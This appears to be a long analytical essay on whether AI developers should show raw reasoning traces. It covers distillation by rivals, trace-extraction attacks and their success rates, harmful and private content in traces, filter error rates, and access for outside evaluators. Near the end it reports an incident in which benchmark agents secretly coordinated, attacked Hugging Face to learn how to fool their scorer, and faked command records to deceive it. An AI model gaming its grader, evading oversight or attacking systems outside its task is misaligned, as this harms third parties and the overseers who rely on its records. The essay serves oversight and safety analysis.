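A trace contains many more useful steps than an answer does. In the earlier example about the chance of rolling at least one six with three dice, a student that trains on "About 42%" learns nothing it could apply to four dice. From the raw trace, it can learn to find the chance of no six and subtract that from one, which for four dice gives 1 − 625/1296, or about 52%. It can also learn to notice a double count and start again. But the one-line summary also includes the main idea, subtracting the chance of no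 six from one, so a developer that shows summaries still teaches its rivals something.

The best-known evidence that traces make good training data is from early 2025. *The Trace Is the Teacher* (TheSequence, 2026) recounts how DeepSeek had R1 write around 800,000 worked solutions, filtered them for correctness and readability, and used them to fine-tune six existing open models with 1.5 billion to 70 billion parameters. DeepSeek used no reinforcement learning on these models. It reported that the 32-billion-parameter model solved 72.6% of the problems on the 2024 AIME, the mathematics exam on which o1 had scored 74%. When DeepSeek instead trained the same starting model with reinforcement learning and no traces, it solved 47%.

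Within weeks, researchers at Stanford and elsewhere found in an experiment called s1 that far fewer traces could be enough. They fine-tuned another 32-billion-parameter model on 1,000 questions, with traces from Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking, whose reasoning users could still read. Its score on the same exam rose from 26.7% to 50%, and to 56.7% when the researchers made it reason for longer. Before fine-tuning, the model could already do a good deal of mathematics, so the traces probably taught it to use that ability in longer reasoning more than they taught it new mathematics.

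Both experiments are old by the standards of the field. They show that a student model can learn a lot from raw reasoning, but neither compared raw reasoning with summaries, so they don't show how much less a student would learn if the developer published a summary instead.

A rival may not need to learn from the strongest model, either. *Reinforcement Learning Teachers of Test Time Scaling* (June 2025) trained a model with 7 billion parameters to write explanations that help a student model learn. Students learned more from its unedited output than from carefully processed traces of models orders of magnitude larger. If this also holds for harder subjects, a rival that can't get a leading model's traces has other sources of good training text.

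### What did OpenAI find when it compared traces with summaries?

In November 2026, OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation* described an internal study that made the missing comparison. To measure how much additional cyber capability a teacher model's exact traces would pass on, OpenAI trained two versions of the same pretrained student on the teacher's programming and defensive cybersecurity work. One version learned from what users normally see: final answers, reasoning summaries and the model's interactions with tools. The other had access to the exact traces.

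According to OKDIARIO's *OpenAI dice que intentan copiar el razonamiento interno de sus modelos* (2026), a Spanish news report, the student with the exact traces usually did better after supervised fine-tuning than the student that had seen only summaries and other visible material. After further reinforcement learning, the student with the traces stayed ahead only when OpenAI let it use the largest amount of computation tested, and with less computation the other student did better. OpenAI still concluded that protecting the reasoning could limit the transfer of skills useful for cyberattacks.

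Other accounts of the second stage are more favourable to OpenAI's conclusion. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Strengthens AI Model Safeguards Against Unauthorised Attacks* reports that the advantage "persisted at higher inference budgets", meaning when the student could use more computation to answer. O'Shei writes that students with exact traces did better after both stages and doesn't mention a budget. OKDIARIO's account is consistent with Asianet Newsable's if "higher" refers to the top of the range. Only OKDIARIO reports that the ranking reversed at lower budgets, which is the most important detail for deciding whether summaries are safer.

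The study's design offers a way to measure the added risk from exact traces. In an invented example, a student solves 20 out of 100 security tasks before learning from the teacher, 40 after training on visible material, and 45 after training on exact traces. Hiding the traces would prevent 5 of the 25 additional successes, but anyone with a customer account could still get the other 20. The press accounts give no scores, so outsiders can't tell whether the real proportion is closer to a tenth or a half.

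Reinforcement learning makes the added risk harder to judge. A well-funded copier would probably use it, since it is a standard way to train reasoning models. If OKDIARIO's account is right, that copier would gain from raw traces only if it also ran the finished copy with a large reasoning budget. This may be because long traces teach the student model to reason at length, which helps when it can finish and hurts when it has to stop early. The reported results don't test this explanation.

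On the reported results, raw traces add most to the danger from determined users of a copied model who can pay for long reasoning, such as a group that lets the model search a valuable piece of software for days to find one weakness. They may add little or nothing to a rival product that sells cheap answers to millions of people, because the company selling it couldn't afford such long reasoning. This conclusion rests on a single internal study of one kind of skill, and the difference at small budgets could be noise.

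### Can the safety argument be separated from the commercial one?

On safety, OpenAI argues that a copy can acquire a model's dangerous skills without its safeguards. Some of a hosted model's safeguards are classifiers on the developer's servers, which a student can't learn from text. The student's owner also decides what the student refuses to do. OpenAI thinks blocking harmful requests to the teacher doesn't solve this, because a student could learn skills useful for attacks from many harmless answers about programming and defence. The Frontier Model Forum makes the same general argument about copies without safety measures.

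Some evidence suggests that a student model can pick up a teacher's skill without its restrictions. Yu, Mamidanna and Gorlla (2026), in *What a Distilled Model Inherits From Its Teacher*, trained American open models on the output of DeepSeek V4 Flash. The teacher's censorship score was 45 points higher on questions sensitive in China than on matched control questions. The students got better at financial reasoning but were no more censored than before. The researchers work for a company that sells AI models, they tested one narrow skill, and political censorship is not the same as refusing to help with a cyberattack. Even so, the result is what we would expect if OpenAI's argument is right.

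In the same experiment, though, a model trained on its own output reached the same financial score as one that learned from the more advanced DeepSeek model, so the stronger teacher wasn't necessary, at least for that task.

The commercial motive is easier to document. In January 2025, Sherry reported in *OpenAI Seems Concerned That DeepSeek Copied Its Work* that OpenAI's terms forbade customers to use its output to develop competing models. Yet OpenAI also offered its own distillation service for improving small models that do specific tasks. The ban depends on whether the student model would compete with OpenAI, not on whether it would be dangerous or have safeguards. Sherry also noted that some people found the complaint ironic, since OpenAI had gathered data from across the internet and faced lawsuits from The New York Times and others over copyrighted work.

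The two motives mostly lead to the same policy, so a company's decision to hide traces reveals little about its motive. But a developer worried only about misuse could publish traces from its weaker models, or traces about subjects such as medieval history. It also would not object to a rival that copied its model and added equally good safeguards, while a developer worried only about competition would object to that rival most of all.

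OpenAI and Anthropic withhold raw traces on all subjects, and Anthropic does so even for its smallest models. Competition explains such a broad restriction more easily than safety does. But a company might also avoid sorting traces by subject because the sorting would be expensive and its classifiers would make mistakes. OpenAI's point about harmless programming tasks gives it a good reason to withhold traces for all programming tasks, but not for all history questions.

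OpenAI's safety argument could be right even if the company profits from it. But its financial interest is a reason for someone else to repeat the study, publish the scores, and test more than one kind of dangerous skill.

### Who did OpenAI and Anthropic accuse in 2026?

OpenAI told the US Congress in February 2026 about activity suggesting that DeepSeek was trying to distil advanced American models, according to OKDIARIO. More detailed accusations followed in September, most of them about Moonshot AI, the Chinese company that develops the Kimi models.

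OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* describes an effort, begun in the first week of July, to extract protected reasoning. On 24 and 25 July, OpenAI saw more than 4,000 users send 16,000 requests that fitted a pattern of extraction. It then found related activity in a cluster of more than 15,000 users, which it says it had fully disrupted by 28 July. The Tribune's *OpenAI says it disrupted large-scale effort to copy its AI model capabilities* reports that OpenAI attributed a core cluster of this activity to people associated with Moonshot, but wasn't sure that everyone involved belonged to a single operation.

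These numbers count attempts. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI says actors linked to China-based Moonshot AI spearheaded a campaign* notes that OpenAI gave no success rate and did not say how many of the users it had linked to Moonshot. Nobody outside the company can tell from these figures how much reasoning the operators obtained, or whether any of it was used to train a model.

Earlier in September, Anthropic had accused laboratories based in China of running seven distillation campaigns, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Compaction Flaw Exposed AI Reasoning to Researchers*. Tom's Hardware reports that Anthropic found Moonshot had relayed almost 300,000 customer requests to Claude through 5,380 fraudulent accounts in one ten-day period. Anthropic also claimed that Moonshot had obtained full reasoning traces from Claude. The Russian news article *OpenAI заявила, что поймала китайский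 стартап Moonshot AI на дистилляции скрытых рассуждений* (2026) names Alibaba among the other developers that Anthropic accused of secretly using Claude for training.

Moonshot denied in July that it created its Kimi K3 model by distillation. The denial predates the September reports, so it doesn't address their details. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, did not accuse Moonshot of copying his company's models that month, and Tom's Hardware quotes him as calling it "too early" to judge.

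American officials were already paying attention to distillation. In April, Toner (2026) cited disclosures about it from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic in testimony to the Senate Judiciary Committee. She also said AI companies face a trade-off between preventing misuse and keeping their products easy to use. A June report by CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, listed adversarial distillation, industrial espionage and efforts to close the gap in computing power as ways China could catch up.

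By late July, news reports said the United States planned to investigate and sanction Chinese AI companies. China's commerce ministry replied on 27 July that the accusations lacked a factual and legal basis, according to unwire.hk's *美國 AI 加強反蒸餾* (2026). The ministry said Chinese companies had invested in basic research for years, and it in turn accused American companies of distilling Chinese models.

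The accusers hold most of the evidence and compete with the companies they accuse. Still, their reports give specific dates and account numbers, so they are more than general complaints about a rival's success. They also describe continuing activity. OpenAI says its weekly action against distillation has affected between thousands and tens of thousands of accounts, and that the pace rose markedly over the summer.

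At least one Chinese developer doubts that copying is worthwhile. ByteDance's founder, Zhang Yiming, told staff in July that the company would not rely on distillation to improve its models even if it fell behind for a time, according to IT之家's *字节朱文佳回应“Seed 为何不蒸馏”* (2026). Zhu Wenjia, who leads some of ByteDance's model training, gave two reasons in December. The first was that adding a lot of distilled data improves a model so quickly that its developers can't tell whether their earlier training was any good. The second was that Zhu expects the data to lose value as reasoning traces become harder to read and models do more of their reasoning without words.

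Zhu has an interest in making ByteDance look independent, but his prediction fits the decline in monitorability that OpenAI measured in Astra. If he is right, traces from later models will be less useful to copiers for much the same reason they are less useful to readers. But copiers may lose less than readers do, because a short trace from a very strong model could leave out most of what a suspicious user wants to know and still contain an idea that a weaker model would never have found.

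### Does hiding the traces work?

In 2026, researchers showed that outsiders could recover protected reasoning from models made by OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. The Tribune reports that OpenAI investigated and confirmed the findings. OpenAI fixed a further gap on 23 October, according to Infosecurity Magazine.

OpenAI then reported a large improvement with GPT-6.2 Astra. It trained the model to recognize extraction attempts, added classifiers that inspect inputs and outputs, and looked for coordinated groups of accounts. It tested these defenses with automated attacks from six models that adapted to the system's responses. It tried to recover reasoning from an earlier request and from the current one.

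| Reasoning that the attack sought | Success against GPT-6 Astra, original safeguards | Success against GPT-6.2 Astra, new safeguards | Average attempts per success, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| From an earlier request | 54.0% | 0.2% | 1.9 → 500 |
| From the current request | 22.9% | 0.9% | 4.4 → 111 |

The last column is one divided by the success rate. An attacker would choose the easier target, so the number of attempts needed to get one trace rose from about 2 to about 111, roughly sixty times as many. Each additional attempt also gives OpenAI another chance to notice the account.

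The older figures weaken the case for hiding traces. With a success rate of 54%, a skilled attacker needed about two attempts to get a trace that honest customers could not get at all. Hiding traces stopped customers from checking what the model was doing, but only slightly inconvenienced the people OpenAI most wanted to exclude. The new figures make the policy much easier to defend.

But OpenAI ran these tests itself, on its own models. Its automated attackers could try only the approaches they generated, and a person might find a different one, as outside researchers had done earlier in the year. An average can also hide one attack that works well. The results would be more convincing if a group with no stake in them tried to break the new safeguards and published its success rate.

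Even low success rates may not protect a model from a patient copier. If each of the 16,000 requests in July had been one attempt to recover current reasoning, a success rate of 22.9% would have produced about 3,700 traces. A rate of 0.9% would have produced 144, well short of the 1,000 used in s1, though someone could reach that number by repeating the effort for several weeks. At the lower rate, collecting as many traces as DeepSeek generated with R1 would take about 89 million attempts. Hiding traces now seems likely to prevent large-scale collection, but less likely to prevent someone from getting a small set.

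Some evidence also comes from outside the laboratories' tests. On 12 October, Anthropic said early evidence suggested that new protections had cut the data unauthorized distillers took from Claude by about 90% to 99%. In November, a researcher at a large Chinese technology company told the news site 36Kr that getting useful data might now take ten attempts instead of one. Another person in the AI data business thought the restrictions could affect Chinese models more than the limits on chips do. unwire.hk, which reported all of this, noted that the companies' figures do not mean distillation has become impossible.

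Needing ten times as many attempts is equivalent to a 90% reduction per attempt, so the Chinese researcher's remark agrees with the low end of Anthropic's estimate. Both concern distillation in general, though, not only distillation from reasoning. Some of the effect probably comes from closing fraudulent accounts, which a developer could do even if it showed every honest customer the raw reasoning.

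Publishing traces would remove most of this protection for them, because any ordinary request would return one without an attack. A developer could still limit each customer's requests and close suspicious accounts, but it would have to distinguish a rival's bulk collection from a large customer's normal work.

### Could a developer publish traces that are hard to learn from?

Some researchers want to avoid the choice between raw traces and short summaries. They try to produce traces that people can read but that make poor training data. *Antidistillation Sampling* (2025) proposed doing this while the teacher writes. A model normally chooses each token according to scores that it gives to the candidates. The method changes those scores with the help of a second model, which stands in for the unknown student:

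adjusted score = teacher's score + λ × estimated harm to the student's training

When λ is zero, the teacher writes as usual. As λ increases, the teacher more often picks plausible tokens that would make a student worse. If λ is too high, the teacher's own answers also get worse. When the researchers compared teachers of equal accuracy, students trained on the altered traces did significantly worse on two sets of problems than students trained on ordinary traces.

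Later work found problems with the method. *Conflict-Aware Logit Adapters for Utility-Preserving Anti-Distillation* (2026) reports that a teacher could stay accurate but, when asked a question in English, switch to another language partway through its reasoning. The trace became harder to copy partly because it was harder to read. Such a trace would give little help to a customer trying to debug a prompt.

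Reinforcement learning may also undo the protection. *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tested traces altered at three strengths on a student with half a billion parameters, and found that the protection broke easily after this training. OpenAI similarly found that the advantage of exact traces over summaries shrank or reversed after reinforcement learning. In both cases, the training seems to make the quality of the original teaching text less important. Results from such a small student may not hold for a leading model, but a developer should not count on altered traces to stop a rival that can afford reinforcement learning.

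A copier can also select what it trains on. *The Distillation Game* (Allouah, Haghifam and colleagues, 2026) starts from the problem that the same outputs can make a model both more helpful and easier to imitate. It treats copying as a contest in which the copier gives more weight to the most valuable examples, while the developer tries to suppress them without making the model much less useful. A developer also can't recall traces that others have saved, so any changes made to protect them would have to work against later training methods as well as today's.

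Developers can also leave the teacher unchanged and rewrite its trace afterwards. *Information-Preserving Reformulation of Reasoning Traces for Antidistillation* (2025) looks at the remarks models make to themselves as they work. These remarks tell a human reader little about the reasoning, but a student gives them low probabilities, so they add a lot to the error that drives its training. The researchers tried to keep the information people need while making the text less useful to a student, and they checked the result with similarity measures and human judges.

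Ma, Yeoh and colleagues (2026), in *Protecting Language Models Against Unauthorized Distillation through Trace Rewriting*, also rewrite traces after the teacher has produced them. They want the rewritten traces to be less useful for training and to carry a watermark, a hidden pattern that would later show up in a student and identify its teacher. A watermark doesn't prevent copying, but it could help settle disputes like the one over Kimi K3, where the accusers have published counts of requests and the accused company denies that distillation produced its model.

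Antidistillation sampling changes what the teacher writes and then uses as its working memory. The reader sees the real trace, but the developer has interfered with the reasoning, perhaps including the parts its own monitor relies on. Rewriting leaves the original intact for the monitor but gives the reader an edited version, so the reader has to trust the editor. A rewritten trace is therefore a very detailed summary, and it would not satisfy someone who suspects the developer of leaving things out.

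A rewritten trace might still suit programmers, who mostly need the details that ordinary summaries omit. Before offering rewritten traces, a developer could give programmers faulty prompts to fix with a raw trace, a rewritten one or the current summary. It could also train a student model on each version, including a round of reinforcement learning. If the rewritten traces helped programmers nearly as much as raw ones and improved the student model no more than summaries did, fear of copying would no longer be a good reason to withhold them.

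## What harmful or private material can reasoning expose?

A developer might want to hide parts of a reasoning trace because they contain harmful or private material, even if rivals could learn nothing from them. A model can work out much of a dangerous answer in its reasoning before refusing to give it. The reasoning can also repeat a stranger's medical record, or the confidential instructions of the business that deployed the model, even if the final answer omits them.

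Developers mostly shape how a model's answers read, and they have good reason to leave its reasoning trace alone so that the trace stays useful for monitoring. *HarmThoughts* (2026), a test set for detecting harmful behaviour in traces, notes that safety constraints are weaker on traces because the model uses traces as working memory. Weaker constraints make a trace more informative to a monitor but also less fit to publish.

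Models also tend to write a fact down when deciding whether to share it. *AgentTell* (2026), a study of agents that use web browsers, describes a case where Gemini had to keep a user's subscription private. It reasoned that opening a particular guide would mean "disclosing that the user has a Plus plan", and it chose general help instead. Anyone who could read that reasoning would have learned about the plan.

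### How much more harmful are traces than answers?

In *The Hidden Risks of Large Reasoning Models*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2025) gave four sets of unsafe requests to DeepSeek's R1 and to a 70-billion-parameter model distilled from it. GPT-4o then judged each reasoning trace and each answer by the same criteria. The table gives the percentages of traces and answers it judged safe.

| Requests | R1's answers | R1's traces | Distilled model's answers | Distilled model's traces |
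|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breaches of laws or company policies | 51.6 | 48.5 | 46.0 | 40.4 |
| Help with cyberattacks | 7.4 | 4.8 | 22.3 | 20.2 |
| Misuse of a tool that runs code | 49.6 | 38.9 | 43.2 | 35.0 |
| Jailbreak prompts | 33.2 | 18.9 | 28.7 | 15.3 |

The traces were less safe than the answers in all eight comparisons, by 2 to 14 percentage points. In the worst cases, the model listed useful techniques before identifying the request as illegal and refusing. In milder cases, it identified the problem early and looked for a legitimate alternative, but mentioned some related general information in the process.

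In *SafeChain*, Jiang, Xu and colleagues (2025) found that, across seven models in the R1 family, a safe answer followed an unsafe reasoning trace in 22.4% of responses to one set of harmful requests and 8.1% of responses to a set of jailbreak prompts. Showing users the traces as well as the answers would therefore have raised the share of responses with visible unsafe text from 36.5% to 58.9% for the first set and from 43.0% to 51.1% for the second. The exact percentages are uncertain because an automated judge decided what was unsafe, and it agreed with people 88% of the time in a pilot test.

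Hiding the traces would therefore have removed some of the harmful text these models produced, but most of it was in their answers. A model that nearly always refuses harmful requests would produce little harmful text in its answers, so its traces could be the main source.

There is less evidence about leading hosted models, because outsiders can't normally read their traces. The abstract of *Stealing Reasoning Traces from Proprietary LLM APIs*, which Schneier (2026) quotes in *Stealing AI Reasoning Traces*, reports that hidden reasoning contained hazardous information even when the final answer was a safe refusal. The problem therefore extends beyond early open models, but the abstract doesn't report how often it occurs.

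### Private data in traces

Green, Gubri and colleagues (2025), in *Leaky Thoughts*, studied models acting as personal assistants. They invented 20 people with 26 personal details each, such as age and health conditions, and placed each person in eight situations, such as booking a restaurant or a medical appointment. This gave 4,160 questions about whether the assistant should share a given detail. The researchers told the models to write placeholders in their reasoning instead of the real information.

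The models rarely followed the instruction to use placeholders. Seven of the eight reasoning models used one in about 1% of their traces or fewer, and R1 did so in 5.4%. The share of traces containing real personal data ranged from 19% to 78%. In about three-quarters of the leaks the researchers examined by hand, the model had restated the detail it was asked for. For example, a model asked for someone's age would write down the age and then consider whether to reveal it.

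When Green and colleagues raised the reasoning allowance of three models from 175 to 1,050 tokens, the models' answers protected privacy better, with their privacy score rising by almost 10 percentage points. But the share of reasoning traces that used private data also rose, by about 12 points.

Private details in a reasoning trace cause harm when they reach someone other than the person they describe, as can happen when a business uses one model to serve many customers. A user who sees his own age in his own assistant's trace is not harmed. In *Red-Teaming a Sovereign LLM, Its Reasoning and Its Training Stages*, Otroshi Shahreza (2026) tested models in roles such as a hospital's patient portal and a tax office's assistant. Each model had the records of three invented people and a rule that the logged-in user could see only his own. Most of the requests were for information about someone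 else.

Depending on the model, between 3% and 49% of complete replies revealed protected information in the reasoning but not in the answer. For Qwen3 8B, a small open model, turning on reasoning reduced leaks in answers from 55% to 42%, but 65% of its replies exposed a protected record in either the reasoning or the answer. A hospital that checked only the answers would have concluded that reasoning made the model more private. Another model repeated protected records in up to 32% of its replies to questions unrelated to personal data.

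Otroshi Shahreza also told the models not to repeat personal data in their reasoning, but this didn't significantly reduce the leaks for any of them. That fits OpenAI's finding in early 2026 that most models it tested had little control over what appears in their reasoning. GPT-6 Astra might follow such an instruction, but a model that can keep a patient's name out of its reasoning may also be able to keep out things that a monitor needs to see.

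Businesses can expose their confidential instructions in the same way, which is one reason OpenAI advises against showing gpt-oss's raw traces to end users.

### What do the safeguards cost?

Anthropic encrypted passages about topics such as child safety, cyber attacks and dangerous weapons in Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning traces. Users instead saw the message "the rest of the thought process is not available for this response".

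Green and colleagues instead redacted the model's own copy of the trace. After a model finished reasoning, they replaced the private data in its trace with placeholders, then let it answer. The models became 3 percentage points more discreet on average, but they shared 8 points fewer of the details they were supposed to share. A developer can avoid this loss by redacting only the reader's copy, as Anthropic did.

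The wording of Anthropic's message suggests that the display stopped at the flagged passage, so users would also have missed any harmless reasoning after it. A programmer repairing a security flaw would probably lose text more often than a historian, because an explanation of the flaw can resemble help with an attack. The programmer could at least see from the message that some reasoning was missing.

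Filters also make mistakes, and they make more on traces than on answers. *TRACE* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 filter models on 5,000 traces and their answers. The filter with the best balance of errors missed 13.65% of unsafe traces and wrongly flagged 15.77% of safe ones. It missed 10.60% of unsafe answers and wrongly flagged 14.76% of safe ones. *ReasoningShield* (2025) offers one explanation, which is that traces are much longer than answers and include abandoned attempts and self-contradictions that can obscure an unsafe passage.

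False positives would be the larger problem in ordinary use, where most traces are harmless. Suppose 100 out of 100,000 traces are unsafe. At the error rates above, the filter would catch 86 of them but also hide about 15,750 safe traces, so more than 99% of the traces it hid would be harmless. In practice it would probably hide fewer safe traces, because many of those in the test were about dangerous subjects and ordinary ones would look less suspicious. A developer can also make its filter less sensitive, though it would then miss more unsafe text. Anthropic said it aimed to encrypt passages rarely and only when the potential for harm was high.

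Hiding only the harmful sentences is harder still. Wu and colleagues tested whether filters that explain their verdicts could identify the passage that justified each one. The best filter scored 14.88 on traces, where 100 means a perfect match with the passages the researchers had collected. A developer using such a filter would have to hide long stretches of text, or the whole trace, to be reasonably sure of removing the harmful part. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google may have better filters that they don't release.

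A developer that shows summaries, as OpenAI recommends for chat products built on gpt-oss, doesn't have to find the exact passage to remove. But summaries remove detail for every reader, including those whose traces contained nothing harmful. Readers also may not know that the summarizer left something out, whereas Claude 3.7 Sonnet's users got a notice when reasoning was withheld.

Summaries can reveal secrets too. *Evaluating Language Model Reasoning about Confidential Information* (2025) found that Gemini 2.5 Flash almost never revealed a password in its answers but often did so in the reasoning summaries that Google's API returned. In one scenario, the model had to withhold a campfire story unless the user supplied the password "EnchantedEvening". That phrase contains nothing that a summarizer screening for weapons or abuse would be expected to remove.

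The business that set the password could catch it with a simple search, because it knows what to look for. A search works less well for a diagnosis. Otroshi Shahreza found that most models reasoned in English, sometimes translating German, French or Italian records, so a search for the original words could miss the diagnosis. A hospital would be safer if it never gave the model other patients' records.

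A developer could also train the model to write safer traces. Jiang and colleagues did this with two models, which became safer and kept their performance on six mathematics and coding tests. But training the traces directly could hide bad behaviour from a monitor without stopping that behaviour. A developer that values monitoring therefore has good reason to filter the traces instead, even if the filter is crude.

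### Does visible reasoning help people plan jailbreaks?

Anthropic worries that visible reasoning could help people plan jailbreaks. This is plausible because a refusal alone reveals little, while a trace may also show why the model refused and how close it came to complying. The same information could help honest users. If a model refuses a nurse's question about overdoses, she could see from the trace that the refusal was based on a wrong assumption about her purpose, and explain why she asked.

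Redacting dangerous passages does little to reduce the risk of revealing why a model refused a request. The model's explanation is usually harmless in itself, so a filter for content about weapons or cyberattacks would let it through. A brief summary would hide more, though it might still include the reason for the refusal.

In 2025, Anthropic called its evidence of such an effect anecdotal, and the experiments above don't settle the question. *When Models Outthink Their Safety* (2025) found that reasoning made models less safe, which is sometimes relevant to the debate. With reasoning turned on, the share of harmful answers from the largest Qwen3 model it tested rose from 30.9% to 41.5%, and two smaller models also got worse. But the researchers varied whether the model reasoned, not whether anyone could read the reasoning, and hiding the reasoning would not have changed those answers.

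Comparing models from different companies also doesn't show whether seeing raw traces helps people get past safeguards. In the study by Zhou and colleagues, OpenAI's o3-mini, whose raw trace was hidden, resisted jailbreak prompts better than R1 did. But the prompts came from an existing collection, so nobody had used R1's traces to improve them, and the two models had different safety training. A fair test would give one group of testers a model's answers, another summaries of its reasoning, and a third its raw traces, then compare how often and how quickly each group got past the safeguards.

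### Secrets that users can't see

Hiding reasoning creates its own privacy risk, because customers may not realize that their software often stores an encrypted copy of the trace. *Let's talk about encrypted reasoning*, a post on a cryptography blog, reports that its writer had not known the API sent one.

Programmers sometimes publish logs of an agent's work so that others can study or reproduce it. They can delete a password from the visible conversation, but they can't check whether the encrypted reasoning repeats it. *Stealing Reasoning Traces from Proprietary LLM APIs* examined 6,708 public logs and recovered personal information and login credentials from the encrypted reasoning, including 62 different API keys (codes that give software access to an account) from real users' sessions.

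Of 704 sensitive items recovered from real sessions, 640 were visible in the conversation, so ordinary carelessness exposed far more of them than encryption did. The other 64 appeared nowhere in the visible conversation, so even a careful user could not have found and removed them.

The Japanese news site ASCII.jp reported in *AIの“秘密の思考”が抜き取られるおそれ* (2026) that the companies had since added protections and that the researchers' method no longer worked. It advised developers who had published such logs to check for exposed credentials and replace them if necessary. Users can also delete the encrypted text before sharing a log. If they could read the reasoning, they could remove only the secrets, though anyone who forgot would expose those secrets to everyone who read the log.

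### Which risks grow with capability?

Stronger models may produce harmful traces less often. Jiang and colleagues found that in the R1 family, the share of safe responses to one set of harmful requests rose from 19.2% for the smallest model to 84.7% for the full R1. But a stronger model's failures can do more damage. Zhou and colleagues found that when a reasoning model and a similar model without reasoning both gave unsafe responses, the reasoning model's were generally more useful to someone with bad intentions.

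Filtering is therefore least adequate for models capable enough to help someone cause serious harm. If a filter misses 13.65% of unsafe traces and its errors are independent, at least one of ten unsafe traces will get through 77% of the time. A developer might accept that for insults or crude jokes, but could not for a model able to supply a missing step in making a weapon. The developer has a good case for withholding the whole trace on such dangerous subjects, though not on harmless ones such as spreadsheets.

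Jailbreaks of stronger models are also more dangerous, whether or not visible reasoning makes them easier.

Privacy depends more on what a model can access than on how capable it is. In Otroshi Shahreza's tests, the larger Gemma 4 model exposed protected records in 3% of replies and the smaller one in 16%, but a model from another family, about the size of the larger Gemma, exposed them in 50%. People are likely to give more capable agents access to more of their email, files and accounts, which would put more private data into traces. Businesses can limit this by restricting what each agent can read. They would need to do so even if only the developer saw the traces, because some of the same data also leaks into answers.

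## Can outside evaluators check a model whose reasoning the public cannot see?

Most of the dangers of showing raw traces come from showing them to everyone. A developer could instead show them to a few evaluators, government testers or vetted researchers and require them to keep the contents confidential. People outside the company could still check what the model wrote.

Outside evaluators can check such a model only if they see enough of its reasoning traces. A developer that picks the traces itself could leave out the embarrassing ones, so evaluators need either the complete set or the right to choose their own sample. They also need traces from real use, because a model may behave differently when it recognizes a test. Finally, they need to be free to publish findings the developer dislikes, or the public will learn only what the developer is willing to announce.

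### What did traces add to the Hugging Face investigation?

In July 2026, OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a set of hacking exercises. Each agent had to break into a target program through one specified flaw and retrieve a piece of data. Roughly a third of the exercises turned out to be impossible. OpenAI had intended the agents to work separately, but about 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 went on to attack Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

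OpenAI let two METR employees and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research investigate on its premises. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes what they found in more than 70,000 messages and files from the agents and about 1,300 transcripts with raw traces.

The messages alone would have revealed much of what the agents did, but the traces were better evidence of why they did it. OpenAI had at first reported that the agents broke in to steal solutions, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. The investigators had a model classify the reasoning of 100 agents that joined the attack in its busiest hour. It classified 97 as seeking access to the scorer (the program that graded their work) or information about it, and 89 as seeking solutions or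 records of earlier attempts. The scorer seemed to be the main motive for about 60% of the agents, and solutions or records for about 30%.

The investigators had no time to check the classifications in detail, but they concluded that the agents were mostly trying to learn how to fool the scorer. The agents' aim affects what OpenAI should fix. Restricting access to the answers might have been enough if the agents had been seeking only those, but agents trying to fool a scorer may target any system that could reveal how the scorer works.

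The traces also ruled out the innocent explanation that the agents thought Hugging Face was part of the hacking exercise. One wrote, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra." Others questioned whether the attack was ethical but usually carried on, although one recognized it as malicious and refused to take part.

Reading the actions without the reasoning would have been risky in this case, because some agents had tampered with the record of their actions. They wrongly believed that the scorer would read their transcripts, so they developed a way to appear to run one command while running another. At least 96 transcripts contained such faked commands. In one, the command shown should have printed "REAL", but the recorded output was "SPOOFTEST", and the agent welcomed the successful test in its next piece of reasoning. All the faked commands the investigators found were small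 tests, but the investigators could not rule out better-hidden ones.

The agents showed little interest in faking their reasoning. Wijk and colleagues weren't sure why, but one of their guesses was that the agents had learned not to worry about scorers reading their reasoning, because OpenAI tries not to train on it. If so, OpenAI's restraint gave the outside investigators more candid evidence.

Greenblatt has since worried about losing this kind of evidence. When GPT-6 Astra appeared to solve hard competition mathematics without written working, he called it "extremely concerning", according to TNW's *Astra appears to think without showing its work* (2026). If the agents in the July attack had planned it without writing anything down, he and his colleagues would have had the messages and a partly falsified record of actions, but much less evidence about motives or what each agent knew.

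### What did OpenAI let the investigators see and publish?

At first, the investigators had about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. After they pointed out the gaps, OpenAI invited them back and gave them 1,196 transcripts, including some they already had, that it had found with a simple search for the agents' message board. The investigators had planned to spend two days on site but spent six.

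To test whether the larger set was complete, they drew 100 messages at random and looked in the transcripts for the action that had sent each one. Based on this sample, the agents in the set accounted for well over 95% of the relevant activity on the board. Parts of many transcripts were missing, so the investigators estimated that they had a little over 90% of the activity in the transcripts. Other evaluators could use the same method when a developer won't let them search its systems directly, provided they have a second record to compare with the traces.

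OpenAI and the investigators had agreed on seven questions, which covered what the agents did and how they reasoned, but not how the behaviour had arisen in training or whether it was part of a wider pattern. METR had just proposed that independent investigators examine such causes. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* claims that the safeguards on its public products would have detected the attack. The investigators thought one of these safeguards, the cyber classifiers, would probably have blocked many of the agents' actions, but assessing safeguards was outside their remit.

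OpenAI could also remove any non-public information from the published report. The investigators' private report to OpenAI contained more than 100 passages of raw reasoning. OpenAI limited the public version to 30, citing its intellectual property, and the investigators paraphrased any others they used. Those 30 passages were still far more raw reasoning than OpenAI published. *OpenAI offers straight laced postmortem*, a post on LessWrong, complained that OpenAI's own report had "essentially no verbatim model reasoning".

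METR took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models, worth about $400,000. Wijk and colleagues admit that they worried about discouraging companies from inviting outsiders in, and that this influenced their decisions on drafting and redaction, but they stand by their conclusions. A commenter on LessWrong's copy of the report, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning*, blamed OpenAI for the restrictive terms. The commenter wanted investigators to have the kind of access that the NTSB has when it investigates transport accidents in the United States, and suggested requiring it by law for sufficiently serious incidents.

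### What did the UK institute learn from Astra's traces?

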